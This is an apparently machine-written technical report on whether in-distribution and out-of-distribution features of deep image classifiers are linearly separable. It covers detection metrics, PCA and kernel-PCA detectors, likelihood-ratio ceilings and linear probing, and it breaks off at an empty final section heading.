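# Linear and nonlinear separability of in-distribution and out-of-distribution features in deep neural networks

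## Features, detectors and the claim to be tested

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, even if the picture shows nothing on the list. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, predicted a digit with an average confidence of 91%.

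An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the network's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one, usually with classes absent from training. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies a stricter rule to photographs, counting an image as OOD only if no object from any ID class appears in it, even in the background. OOD detection is the task of identifying OOD inputs. A system that detects one can ask a human, move to a safe state or decline to answer.

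Many detectors use the list of numbers that the network computes just before its answer, and some of the simplest apply only linear operations to that list. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that one such linear detector fails because no linear operation on these numbers can separate ID from OOD inputs, and that a nonlinear mapping solves the problem. Testing that proposal requires knowing what the numbers are, how researchers score a detector, and what "linear" means in this setting.

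### From image to features to class scores

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes a classifier in two parts. The layers before the last one convert the image into a vector, called the penultimate features and written z, and the last layer converts z into class scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the final block produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and averaging over the grid gives a z of 2,048 numbers.

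The last layer computes the class scores, called logits, as Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. Each row of W is the weight vector for one class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

All the nonlinear work on the way to the scores happens before z. The last layer can only draw flat boundaries, as a comparison of two classes shows. The network prefers "cat" to "dog" exactly when

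(w_cat − w_dog) · z + (b_cat − b_dog) > 0,

and the points where the left side equals zero form a flat surface. If the network labels every training image correctly, then a flat surface of this kind must lie between the training features of every two classes. Training pushes hard in that direction. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out, the usual loss, which penalises a low probability on the right class, acts directly on the last layer and presses its input to become linearly separable. On new ID images the separation is only nearly complete, since the network still makes some mistakes.

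Training past zero error tightens the arrangement further. Papyan and colleagues trained three families of networks on seven datasets and found that the features of each class shrank towards their class mean, while the means moved to equal lengths and equal angles from one another. They named this neural collapse. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the same trends appear in many architectures well before training fully converges.

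None of this guarantees anything about OOD inputs. The loss is a sum over training images, all of them ID, so it does not depend on the features of OOD images. The class regions also cover the whole feature space, so every OOD feature vector falls into one of them. It may lie in empty space far from every class mean, or among the features of a class such as dogs. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) states that the definitions of neural collapse apply only to training data.

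Tighter ID clusters do not guarantee better OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training penalty forcing each class into a tighter cluster made OOD detection worse. The literature is unsettled, and two recent papers draw different lessons from the same earlier work by Haas and colleagues. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it for the observation that nearly collapsed features harm OOD separability, while *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites it for a normalisation step that causes early collapse and improves detection. How well a network separates its own classes is therefore poor evidence of how well it separates them from OOD inputs.

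### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A post-hoc detector works on a trained network without changing it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) argue in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that retraining on examples of OOD inputs is impractical because the possible inputs are endless. The detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more familiar inputs, and accepts x as ID if the score reaches a threshold. The standard baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the highest softmax probability as the score. Networks can be highly confident on noise, but the baseline is still useful because this probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones.

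*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 post-hoc detectors by what they use from the network. Some use the class scores alone. Others trim the features or the last layer's weights before computing a score, and a large group measures how far z lies from the ID training features. A few combine features with class scores. The question of linear separability concerns the detectors that work on z.

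A deployed detector has to be an ID-only detector, fitted without examples of the OOD inputs it must detect. The threshold can be set from ID data alone. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) describes the usual choice, which lets a high share of ID data, say 95%, pass. Researchers have been less strict about other settings. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD test set to tune two parameters of their method. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, instead tunes on separate OOD images whose classes do not occur in the test.

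Two numbers summarise a detector's performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

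Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2, and five OOD images the scores 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0.

- **AUROC.** Each ID image can meet each OOD image, which makes 25 pairs. The four ID images with scores from 6 to 9 win all their 20 pairs. The one with score 2 wins only against 1 and 0. The ID image wins 22 of 25 pairs, so AUROC is 88%.
- **FPR95.** The threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images, and with only five that means all of them. It has to drop to 2. The OOD images with scores 5, 4 and 3 then pass as well, so FPR95 is 60%.

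Without the one odd ID image in this example, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be zero. The same detector can therefore look quite different under the two metrics, because FPR95 depends heavily on the ID inputs that look least familiar.

Papers also differ on which group counts as "positive". The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as Liang and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their metric of the same name is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all five OOD images means flagging everything that scores 5 or less, which includes one of the five ID images, so the same ten scores give 20% instead of 60%. AUROC is 88% under either convention, so it is safer to compare between papers.

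### Hyperplanes, subspaces and kernel mappings

A **hyperplane** is a flat boundary that divides a space in two. Two sets of points are linearly separable if a hyperplane can be placed with all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other, as a flat sheet of glass might separate red marbles from blue ones hanging in a room. In the 2,048-dimensional feature space of ResNet-50, a hyperplane has 2,047 dimensions. The sign of w · z + c, for fixed weights w and constant c, shows which side of the hyperplane a feature vector z is on.

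A **linear subspace** is a flat slice of the space on which data may lie. For example, fish that all swim at about the same depth lie near a horizontal plane, so two coordinates nearly fix the position of each one. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such a slice by picking the directions in which the data vary most. To use it as a detector, one fits the slice to centred ID features and measures the distance between a new centred feature vector and its projection onto the slice. This distance, called the reconstruction error, is large for a fish far above or below the others. The detector accepts whatever lies close to the slice, and OOD inputs may lie on both sides of it. A separating hyperplane instead has ID inputs on one side and OOD inputs on the other.

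A **kernel mapping**, written Φ, is a nonlinear function applied to the features so that a linear method can work on the result. For example, if ID points fill a disc of radius 1 and OOD points lie on a ring of radius 2 around it, no straight line separates them. Φ can add a third coordinate, a height equal to each point's squared distance from the centre. The ID points then have heights of at most 1 and the OOD points have a height of exactly 4, so a horizontal plane at height 2.5 separates them. The kernel is the function k(z₁, z₂) = Φ(z₁) · Φ(z₂), which measures how similar two points are after the mapping. Many methods require only k, not an explicit formula for Φ.

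Such a mapping can only rearrange differences that the features still contain. If the network gives a cat and an unfamiliar animal the same z, they also have the same Φ(z), so the mapping cannot recover the difference between them.

### The usual test bed

Most experiments on this question use one of two ID datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, at far higher resolution. Huang and Li assembled the four OOD sets usually paired with ImageNet-1K. They used Textures whole and, for the other three, selected by hand categories they judged absent from ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues later looked through 400 random images from each of many OOD sets, including three of Huang and Li's four, and counted how many contained an ImageNet-1K object.

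| OOD set | Content | Images | Share with an ID object |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| SUN | 50 kinds of natural scene, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | not checked |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 | 59.5% |
| Textures | patterns, such as stripes | 5,640 | 25.6% |

The last column matters because some images labelled OOD contain ID objects. A "hayfield" image from Places shows hay, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and a striped texture may turn out to be a zebra. The benchmark penalises a detector for recognising the zebra. It also rewards detectors for rejecting ID objects. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best of 21 detectors on a strong recent network, EVA02-L, accepted only 25.3% of Places. If nearly 60% of those images contain an ID object, the detector must have rejected ID objects in at least about a third of the set,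 and the benchmark counted those rejections as successes.

Difficulty also varies widely. The same network, again with the best detector for each set, has an FPR95 of 1.2% on iNaturalist and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, a set of 655 images that were in ImageNet's validation data under wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues divide OOD sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, they count a set as near-OOD if its images closely resemble the training classes. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are too diverse for a clear division by resemblance, so they group its OOD sets by how well detectors perform on them, which places iNaturalist and Textures in the easier, far-OOD group. At least two of the four standard sets used to test a claim are therefore of the easier kind. Sampling noise is less of a concern, because with 10,000 OOD images and a fixed threshold, the standard error of FPR95 is at most half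 a percentage point.

For CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues use a different group of OOD sets: house numbers (SVHN), two collections of scenes (LSUN and iSUN), Textures, and Places365, the larger collection from which Places is drawn.

Three kinds of network recur in this report. ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each ResNet block adds a correction to its input. MobileNet is a lighter convolutional network whose z has 1,280 numbers. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and passes information between every pair of them. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and its z has 768 numbers. Because these networks compute z differently and its length varies, a geometric fact about one network's features need not hold for another's.

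### The claim

In 2023, Guan and colleagues used the PCA reconstruction error as a detection score and found that, on its own, it distinguished ID from OOD inputs poorly. They worked around this by multiplying the error by other scores, but did not investigate the cause. Fang and colleagues later wrote that the failure was "possibly due to the linearly-inseparable features" of ID and OOD data. Because PCA is known to do badly on data with curved structure, they proposed applying a kernel mapping to z before running PCA.

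The longer follow-up by Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), which adds a subtitle to the title *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drops the word "possibly" and states that a plain linear subspace is insufficient because real feature distributions are nonlinear. Both papers illustrate the point with t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional points on a flat page while trying to keep neighbours together. These plots are weak evidence for this claim because t-SNE is itself nonlinear and does not preserve flat boundaries. Two groups that overlap on the page may still be separated by a hyperplane in 2,048 dimensions.

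The claim is that linear detectors fail because ID and OOD features are linearly inseparable, and that the kernel mapping corrects this. "Linearly inseparable" has at least three precise readings. The mapping could improve detection even if the features were linearly separable, for instance by changing their scale rather than by straightening a curved boundary. Better detection after a kernel mapping therefore does not establish why the linear detector failed.

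The diagnosis determines what the operator of a deployed classifier's monitor needs to change. If it is right, the network's features already distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but a monitor built on a hyperplane or a flat subspace would miss inputs that a better monitor could catch. The operator could fix this without retraining, by mapping the features that the network already computes. If ID and OOD inputs instead receive the same features with similar probability, no mapping will help, and the operator needs another layer, another network or another way of training. A good hyperplane may also exist but be impossible to find from ID data alone. The operator then lacks information about OOD inputs, which a more flexible boundary does not by itself provide.

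## Stating which kind of separability is meant

A paper that calls ID and OOD features "linearly inseparable" may be denying any of three claims: one about a boundary, one about a flat subspace of the feature space, and one about a ranking. Evidence against one claim may not refute the others.

The **hyperplane claim** is that some hyperplane separates ID features from a given set of OOD features. Real features almost never separate perfectly, so in practice researchers measure the highest AUROC that a linear score w · z can reach. They have to test the score on new inputs, because in 2,048 dimensions a hyperplane can split almost any 2,049 points, whatever their labels. The claim also concerns only one OOD set at a time. One hyperplane may separate ID features from those of plants and another may separate them from those of textures, even if no single hyperplane does both.

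The **subspace claim** is that ID features lie near a linear subspace and OOD features lie further from it. Neural collapse makes the claim about ID features plausible. As *Beyond the Class Subspace* notes, the class means of a collapsed network with C classes form the corners of a simplex with C − 1 dimensions. The simplex for ImageNet-1K has 999 dimensions, so a fully collapsed ResNet-50 would leave 1,049 of its 2,048 dimensions almost empty of ID training features. The argument is weaker for ViT-B/16, whose 768 dimensions are too few for the full simplex. Both calculations concern only ID features, so they don't show where OOD features lie.

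The **ranking claim** is that a detector fitted only on ID data scores OOD inputs as less familiar than ID inputs. This is the claim operators care about, and it is always about a particular detector.

Fang and colleagues infer from the poor results of PCA reconstruction error that in-distribution and out-of-distribution features are linearly inseparable. Those results are evidence against the subspace claim, but linear inseparability would mean that the hyperplane claim is false. Small examples show that the hyperplane claim can hold even when the subspace claim fails.

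### Three examples in two dimensions

In Example 1, the ID points are evenly spaced along the x-axis from −3 to 3. Half of the OOD points lie at height +1 over the same range, and the other half at height −1. PCA on the ID points keeps the x-axis, so a point's reconstruction error is its distance from that axis. The error is 0 for every ID point and 1 for every OOD point, so AUROC is 100%.

A linear score ax + by cannot match this. ID and OOD points have the same spread of x, and the term by raises the scores of half the OOD points by exactly as much as it lowers the scores of the other half. A random ID point therefore scores higher than a random OOD point as often as it scores lower, so AUROC is 50% for every choice of a and b. A hyperplane fails only when both OOD lines are present, since a horizontal boundary at height 0.5 or −0.5 separates either one alone from the ID points.

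A linear score can still be useful here despite an AUROC of 50%. If the score is y and the threshold is 0, the detector accepts every ID point and rejects the whole lower OOD line. Its FPR95 is 50%, compared with 95% for random guessing. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this one-sided separation. It uses a hyperplane that keeps every point of a target class on one side, with as few competing points as possible on that side. The measure is one minus the number of those competing points divided by the size of the target class. With equal numbers of ID and OOD points, Example 1 gives 0.5 when ID is the target and 0 when OOD is the target, because any half-plane containing both OOD lines also contains the ID points between them.

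Example 2 keeps the ID points but moves the OOD points onto the same axis, between x = 5 and x = 6. The vertical line x = 4 now separates the groups perfectly. The reconstruction error is 0 for every point, so every comparison is a tie and AUROC is 50%. The failure of a subspace method such as reconstruction error therefore does not prove that the features are linearly inseparable.

In Example 3, the ID points lie evenly on a ring of radius 2 around the origin, and the OOD points lie evenly on a ring of radius 0.5 inside it. No linear score beats chance, because both groups are symmetric about the origin, but distance from the origin separates them perfectly. PCA does worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 10%. The ID points vary equally in all directions, so no line through the origin fits them better than another, and whichever line PCA keeps, most ID points lie further from it than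 the OOD points do.

Example 3 also shows that a nonlinear mapping can remove separability. Scaling every vector to length 1 moves both rings onto the same circle, and no detector can then tell them apart. This scaling is the simpler of the two mappings that Fang and colleagues propose for real features. The length of real features does carry information. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that, in well-trained networks, statistics of the activations such as their mean are consistently larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. How much the scaling helps or hurts on real features must be measured.

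The ranking claim holds in all three examples for a detector that scores each point by its distance to the nearest ID training point. If the training points are dense, this distance is close to 0 for new ID points and at least 1 for every OOD point. This detector doesn't require OOD examples or a flat boundary.

### The curved boundary of a linear detector

The "linear" detector in Example 1 uses a linear PCA projection, but the error this projection leaves is not a linear function of z. This is why the detector succeeds where every linear score fails.

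Let the columns of U be the orthogonal unit directions that PCA keeps, and let μ be the mean of the ID training features. The matrix P = I − UUᵀ removes the kept directions from a vector and leaves the rest. The squared reconstruction error is

e(z)² = ‖P(z − μ)‖² = (z − μ)ᵀP(z − μ) = zᵀPz − 2μᵀPz + μᵀPμ.

The second step uses PᵀP = P, which holds because removing the same directions twice is the same as removing them once. The term zᵀPz contains products of pairs of features, so the score is quadratic. Fang and colleagues prove an equivalent form, in which the error is the length of the centred vector's projection onto the directions that PCA discards. Squaring the error doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

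The detector accepts every z for which e(z)² is at most some threshold t. If PCA discards one direction, as in Example 1, the accepted region is a slab between two parallel hyperplanes. If it discards two, the region is a round cylinder, and if it keeps none, the region is a ball around the mean. A single hyperplane cannot reproduce any of these shapes. All of them are convex, so a detector that accepts two points also accepts every point on the line segment between them. The method therefore cannot work in Example 3, where accepting the whole ring means accepting its centre too.

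The plain PCA score can also be written as a linear score on quadratic features. It is a weighted sum of the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 and their 2,098,176 distinct pairwise products, plus a constant, with weights that come from ID data alone. An experiment that compares plain PCA with kernel PCA therefore compares two boundaries that are both curved in the original features. If kernel PCA performs better, the result does not show that a flat boundary was the problem.

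A change of units also affects the two notions differently. Wei and colleagues prove that their measure of linear separability stays the same under any affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that keeps distinct points distinct. The best linear AUROC also stays the same, since new weights can undo the stretching, but the reconstruction error can change. Suppose the ID points in Example 1 had a slight random spread in height. Stretching the vertical axis enough would make height the direction of greatest variance. PCA would then keep height and discard x, so the error would measure x, on which the two groups do not differ. A subspace detector can thus fail because of how the network scales its features, even though the scaling does not affect how well the best hyperplane separates the groups.

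### Overlap and curved arrangement

A hyperplane can fail to separate ID from OOD features for two reasons. The groups may occupy different regions that no flat boundary can divide, as in Examples 1 and 3, or they may overlap, so that ID and OOD inputs receive the same feature vectors with similar probability. In the first case, a kernel mapping can make the groups linearly separable. For instance, the squared-distance coordinate that separates a disc from a ring also works in Example 3. No such mapping can separate the groups where they overlap.

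ID and OOD features can easily overlap, because training does not push a classifier to keep information that doesn't help separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dog features fell largely among the cat features in their plot. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the spread of the ID features, reached an AUROC of 53.7%. Overlap is the likelier explanation for this low AUROC, given the plot and a training task that did not require telling cats from dogs. The AUROC alone would not prove overlap, since the detector might have missed a difference between the features.

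The same paper conflates the hyperplane claim with overlap. Li and colleagues train a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on labelled ID and OOD features. They treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an irreducible error that no feature-based method can avoid. In Example 3 such an Oracle would score 50%, so the irreducible error would be 50 percentage points, yet a detector that uses distance from the centre would make no errors. A linear classifier's shortfall limits linear scores, but it limits every detector only if nonlinear scores cannot do better, which needs a separate test.

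Overlap is also a matter of degree, and the degree is the useful quantity for a working detector. Formal definitions can hide it. Under a definition restated in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), two distributions overlap if both have positive density on some region of nonzero size. Any two bell curves satisfy this, however far apart they are. According to the paper, such overlap makes OOD detection unlearnable in one formal setting, if the class of candidate detectors is large enough, but not in another.

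How well two groups can be separated depends on their spread as well as the distance between them. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) illustrates this with two bell curves whose means are 2 apart. The first curve's points would have to move an average distance of 2 to produce the second, whatever standard deviation the curves share. But the curves hardly overlap when that standard deviation is 0.1, and the best possible AUROC is only about 56% when it is 10. A plot of two clouds with clearly different centres is therefore weak evidence of separability unless their widths are also known.

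### The ceiling that overlap sets

The best possible detector on z ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio p(z | OOD) / p(z | ID), which is how many times more probable a feature vector is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score misses fewer OOD inputs while wrongly flagging the same fraction of ID inputs. Its ROC curve is therefore never below another detector's, so no detector on z can have a higher AUROC.

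The ranking does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) models test inputs as a mixture with an unknown OOD share. A larger share makes every input more likely to be OOD, but an input with a higher likelihood ratio is still more likely to be OOD than one with a lower ratio.

No mapping of z can raise this ceiling, by the data-processing inequality. A detector that computes a score S(Φ(z)) after some mapping Φ is still a function of z, so the likelihood ratio on z already matches or beats it. Adding random noise to the mapping does not help. If Φ is invertible, one can recover z from Φ(z), so the ceiling stays the same; Mullhaupt and Peng state this for the whole set of error rates that any test can achieve. If Φ merges different vectors, the ceiling may fall.

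The inequality applies to many methods. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the features in current OOD detectors as outputs of a deterministic function of the network's features, such as one that clips large values. Kernel mappings are also deterministic functions of the network's features.

An example with a single feature, z, illustrates the ceiling. Suppose z is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio of OOD to ID is exp(2z − 2), which increases with z, so the best detector ranks inputs with smaller z as more likely to be ID.

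- **AUROC.** The difference between a random OOD value and a random ID value is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. It is positive with probability 92.1%, so no detector on this feature can exceed an AUROC of 92.1%.
- **FPR95.** Accepting 95% of ID inputs requires a threshold at z = 1.645. Of the OOD inputs, 36.1% lie below it.
- **Sum of the two error rates.** The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one region. Here the region z < 1 attains it, with 84.1% of ID inputs and 15.9% of OOD inputs, a gap of about 68.3 percentage points. Mullhaupt and Peng recover the known bound that the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted sum to at least one minus this distance, which is 31.7%. A threshold at z = 1 reaches the bound exactly.

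Mapping z to eᶻ, to z³ or to the pair (z, z²) changes none of these limits. Mapping it to |z| lowers the best AUROC to 85.5%, because it merges very low values, which are almost all ID, with high values, which are mostly OOD.

Overlap and arrangement can also occur together. Let the OOD inputs have mean 0 as well, but a standard deviation of 3. Every linear score now has an AUROC of 50%, since both distributions are symmetric about 0. The likelihood ratio rises with z², so no detector can exceed the 79.5% that z² reaches. The mapping to z² therefore gains 29.5 points over a linear score, and overlap makes the remaining 20.5 unreachable. A gain from a kernel mapping thus shows that the earlier detector was below the best achievable AUROC, but not that the best achievable AUROC is high.

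The ceiling applies to z, not to the image. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so by the same inequality the ceiling can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. The output of an earlier layer may still distinguish inputs that z does not. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) builds on this possibility by looking for the layer whose output best separates ID from OOD inputs. Training can still make the ID classes more linearly separable towards the end of the network, because a layer can make one difference easier to detect while erasing another.

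### A hyperplane that ID data cannot reveal

The likelihood ratio requires the OOD distribution, which an ID-only detector does not have. Even a perfect model of the ID data does not show which departures from it indicate OOD inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the same pair of normal distributions, with means 0 and 2. A detector that models the ID data perfectly assigns the highest density to values near 0, so it ranks inputs by |z| and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes its fit to the ID data arbitrarily bad, but its ranking approaches the best one and its AUROC rises to 92.1%.

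In one dimension, scoring by ID density instead of a linear score lowers AUROC by less than 7 points, but the gap grows with every added feature that carries no signal. Suppose ID inputs have 2,048 independent features, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 2 in one feature. A linear score on that feature still has an AUROC of 92.1%. The ID density depends only on distance from the mean, which includes the random variation of all 2,048 features. Scoring by density therefore gives an AUROC of about 52%, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts about 94% of OOD inputs. Because the ID distribution is the same in every direction, ID data alone can't show which feature will shift.

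Here the hyperplane claim nearly holds even though the ranking claim nearly fails, and neither overlap nor curvature explains the difference. Li and colleagues use the term "irrelevant features" for directions that do not help with a given OOD set. A more flexible boundary would not remove these features, but an assumption or some evidence about where OOD inputs are likely to differ would help.

### Matching tests to claims

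*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) builds a similar distinction into a benchmark for networks that predict material properties. It calls a failure a method bottleneck if a probe trained with ID and OOD labels separates the features but detectors fitted only to ID data do not, and an encoder bottleneck if the probes fail as well. The classification depends partly on the choice of detectors. Two of the five tasks count as method bottlenecks against the average of 15 detectors, but as mixed cases against the best one. The paper notes that its probes, a linear classifier and a small neural network, bound only what classifiers of those kinds can extract. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence of overlap than the term "encoder bottleneck" suggests.

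| Claim | Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Some hyperplane separates ID features from a given OOD set | Linear labelled probe, scored on fresh features | The groups overlap or have a curved arrangement, if the probe had enough examples |
| ID features lie near a subspace that OOD features leave | PCA on ID features, then the reconstruction errors of both groups | ID features are not flat, or OOD features stay near the same subspace; a good hyperplane may still exist |
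| A given ID-only detector ranks OOD inputs as less familiar | AUROC of that detector | This detector missed the difference; another detector or a labelled probe may find it |
| z distinguishes ID from OOD inputs at all | Flexible nonlinear labelled probe, scored on fresh features | The groups overlap, or the probe was too simple or had too few examples |

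## Measuring linear separability with labelled examples

The direct way to test the hyperplane claim is to search for a hyperplane using labelled examples of both groups. Alain and Bengio proposed training a linear classifier, which they called a probe, on the features of a frozen network. Their probes predicted the ID classes, but they note that the method works with any labels. When the labels are ID and OOD, the probe's score on new images estimates how well a hyperplane can separate the two groups.

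### The procedure

A comparison of a linear and a nonlinear probe takes six steps.

1. Choose the OOD sets and treat each as a separate problem, since the hyperplane claim concerns one set at a time.
2. Run the frozen network once over all images and store z for each. The ID images should be ones the network did not train on. Training features cluster more tightly than new ones, so a probe could otherwise learn to separate old images from new ones.
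3. Split both groups into training, validation and test parts. Near-duplicates should stay in the same part, and so, ideally, should all images of one OOD class.
4. Standardise each feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training part.
5. Fit a regularised logistic regression at several penalty strengths, keep the strength that works best on the validation part, and compute AUROC on the test part.
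6. Fit a nonlinear probe on the same split, with the same care in tuning.

Steps 4 and 5 follow Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, who fit probes to the activations of language models. With y = +1 for ID and y = −1 for OOD, the linear probe minimises the average over training images of

log(1 + exp(−y(w · z + c))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty is essential when a hyperplane separates the training images perfectly. In that case, as Gao and colleagues explain, multiplying w and c by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the loss, so the unpenalised problem has no finite solution.

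The nonlinear probe can be a small neural network or a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The RBF kernel, k(z₁, z₂) = exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²), treats two feature vectors as similar only if they are close, so the boundary can curve around a group of them. Fitting the linear probe is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network probe, so training may not find the best boundary the network can represent.

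Measuring nonlinearity requires comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one on the same split. A linear probe with an AUROC of 80% could be limited by overlap between ID and OOD features, by their curved arrangement, or by too few training images. If a nonlinear probe reaches 95%, allowing a curved boundary adds about 15 points. If it also reaches only 80%, overlap is the more likely cause, though a difference might still appear with a better probe or more data. Comparing an ID-only detector with a nonlinear labelled probe does not isolate nonlinearity, because they differ in both the shape of the boundary and the information they use.

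### What a perfect fit on the training images is worth

In a space with many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a small number of images whatever their labels. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. Take m points in n dimensions, in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points of a plane lying on one line. There are 2^m ways to label each point ID or OOD. A hyperplane can produce

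2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

of these labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same number as the upper limit for any m points, in general position or not.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. For six points, the formula gives 32 of 64, and for ten points, 92 of 1,024, or 9%.

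Dividing the count by 2^m gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane can produce. This share equals the probability that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n heads. It is 100% for up to n + 1 points and exactly 50% at 2(n + 1) points. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) calls 2(n + 1) the capacity of a linear classifier, which is two points for each adjustable weight if the constant c counts as a weight.

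A linear probe on ResNet-50's 2,048 features has 2,049 adjustable weights, so a hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to 2,049 images. The share of possible labellings that a hyperplane can separate is still about 94% at 4,000 images, but it falls to half at 4,098, about 6% at 4,200 and roughly one in a billion at 4,500. A study with 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images would therefore find perfect linear separation on its training data even if the labels were random. With random labels, the probe would score about 50% on new images.

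Real features may not be in general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend Cover's count to data that lie on lower-dimensional sets, and find that the capacity depends on the number of dimensions the data span. If ResNet-50's features, with the constant included, spanned only 1,000 dimensions, the halfway point would drop from 4,098 images to 2,000. The features would have to lie exactly in the smaller space, because even a little variation in the remaining directions returns the halfway point to 4,098. A penalised probe, however, can make little use of that variation.

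Cover's theorem is often used to justify kernel mappings, because mapping features to more dimensions makes any given labelling easier to separate. The same effect means that a probe on all 2,048 features and their pairwise products, with about 2.1 million weights, could fit random labels on all 1.28 million ImageNet-1K training images. Perfect separation of the training features after a kernel mapping is therefore no evidence that the mapping captures the difference between ID and OOD inputs, and the probe has to be scored on new images to show that.

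### Choosing the OOD images

Nonlinearity is hard to measure on far-OOD sets. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on ResNet-50 features and reached an AUROC of 99.8% on the plants of iNaturalist, so a nonlinear probe can gain at most 0.2 points. Near-OOD sets are more informative because a linear probe is more likely to make errors on them that a curved boundary could correct.

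ID objects in the OOD images also distort the result. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set without such objects, NINCO, and found that earlier tests had underestimated many detectors by counting correct acceptances of ID objects as missed OOD inputs. NINCO also divides its images into fine-grained classes, so a researcher can see which kinds of OOD object a probe confuses with ID inputs.

The possible effect on a probe is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of the OOD images have features distributed exactly like those of ID images. A probe that separates all the others perfectly then has an AUROC of

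(1 − q) × 100% + q × 50%.

With the contamination rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, the limit would be 70.3% for Places, 87.2% for Textures and 98.8% for iNaturalist.

Long and colleagues' probe exceeds that limit on iNaturalist. The rate of 2.5% comes from only 400 images, but sampling error is unlikely to account for the whole excess. More plausibly, iNaturalist images that contain ID objects still differ from ImageNet images in other ways. A close-up of a flower with a bee on it contains an ID class, but it resembles other iNaturalist photographs more than it resembles a typical ImageNet photograph of a bee. A probe trained on labelled examples can use any difference between the two collections, including framing, image quality and background. Its score measures how well the features distinguish the datasets, which is not quite the same as how well they distinguish familiar from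 unfamiliar classes.

A second collection of images from the ID classes is a useful control, because a probe that detected only unfamiliar classes would score an AUROC of 50% on it. ImageNet-V2 was gathered to imitate the original ImageNet test images, and the linear probe of Long and colleagues separates it from ImageNet with an AUROC of 66.5%. The probe reaches 98.7% on ImageNet-C, which also has no new classes and consists of ImageNet images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

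### What a classifier has reason to keep

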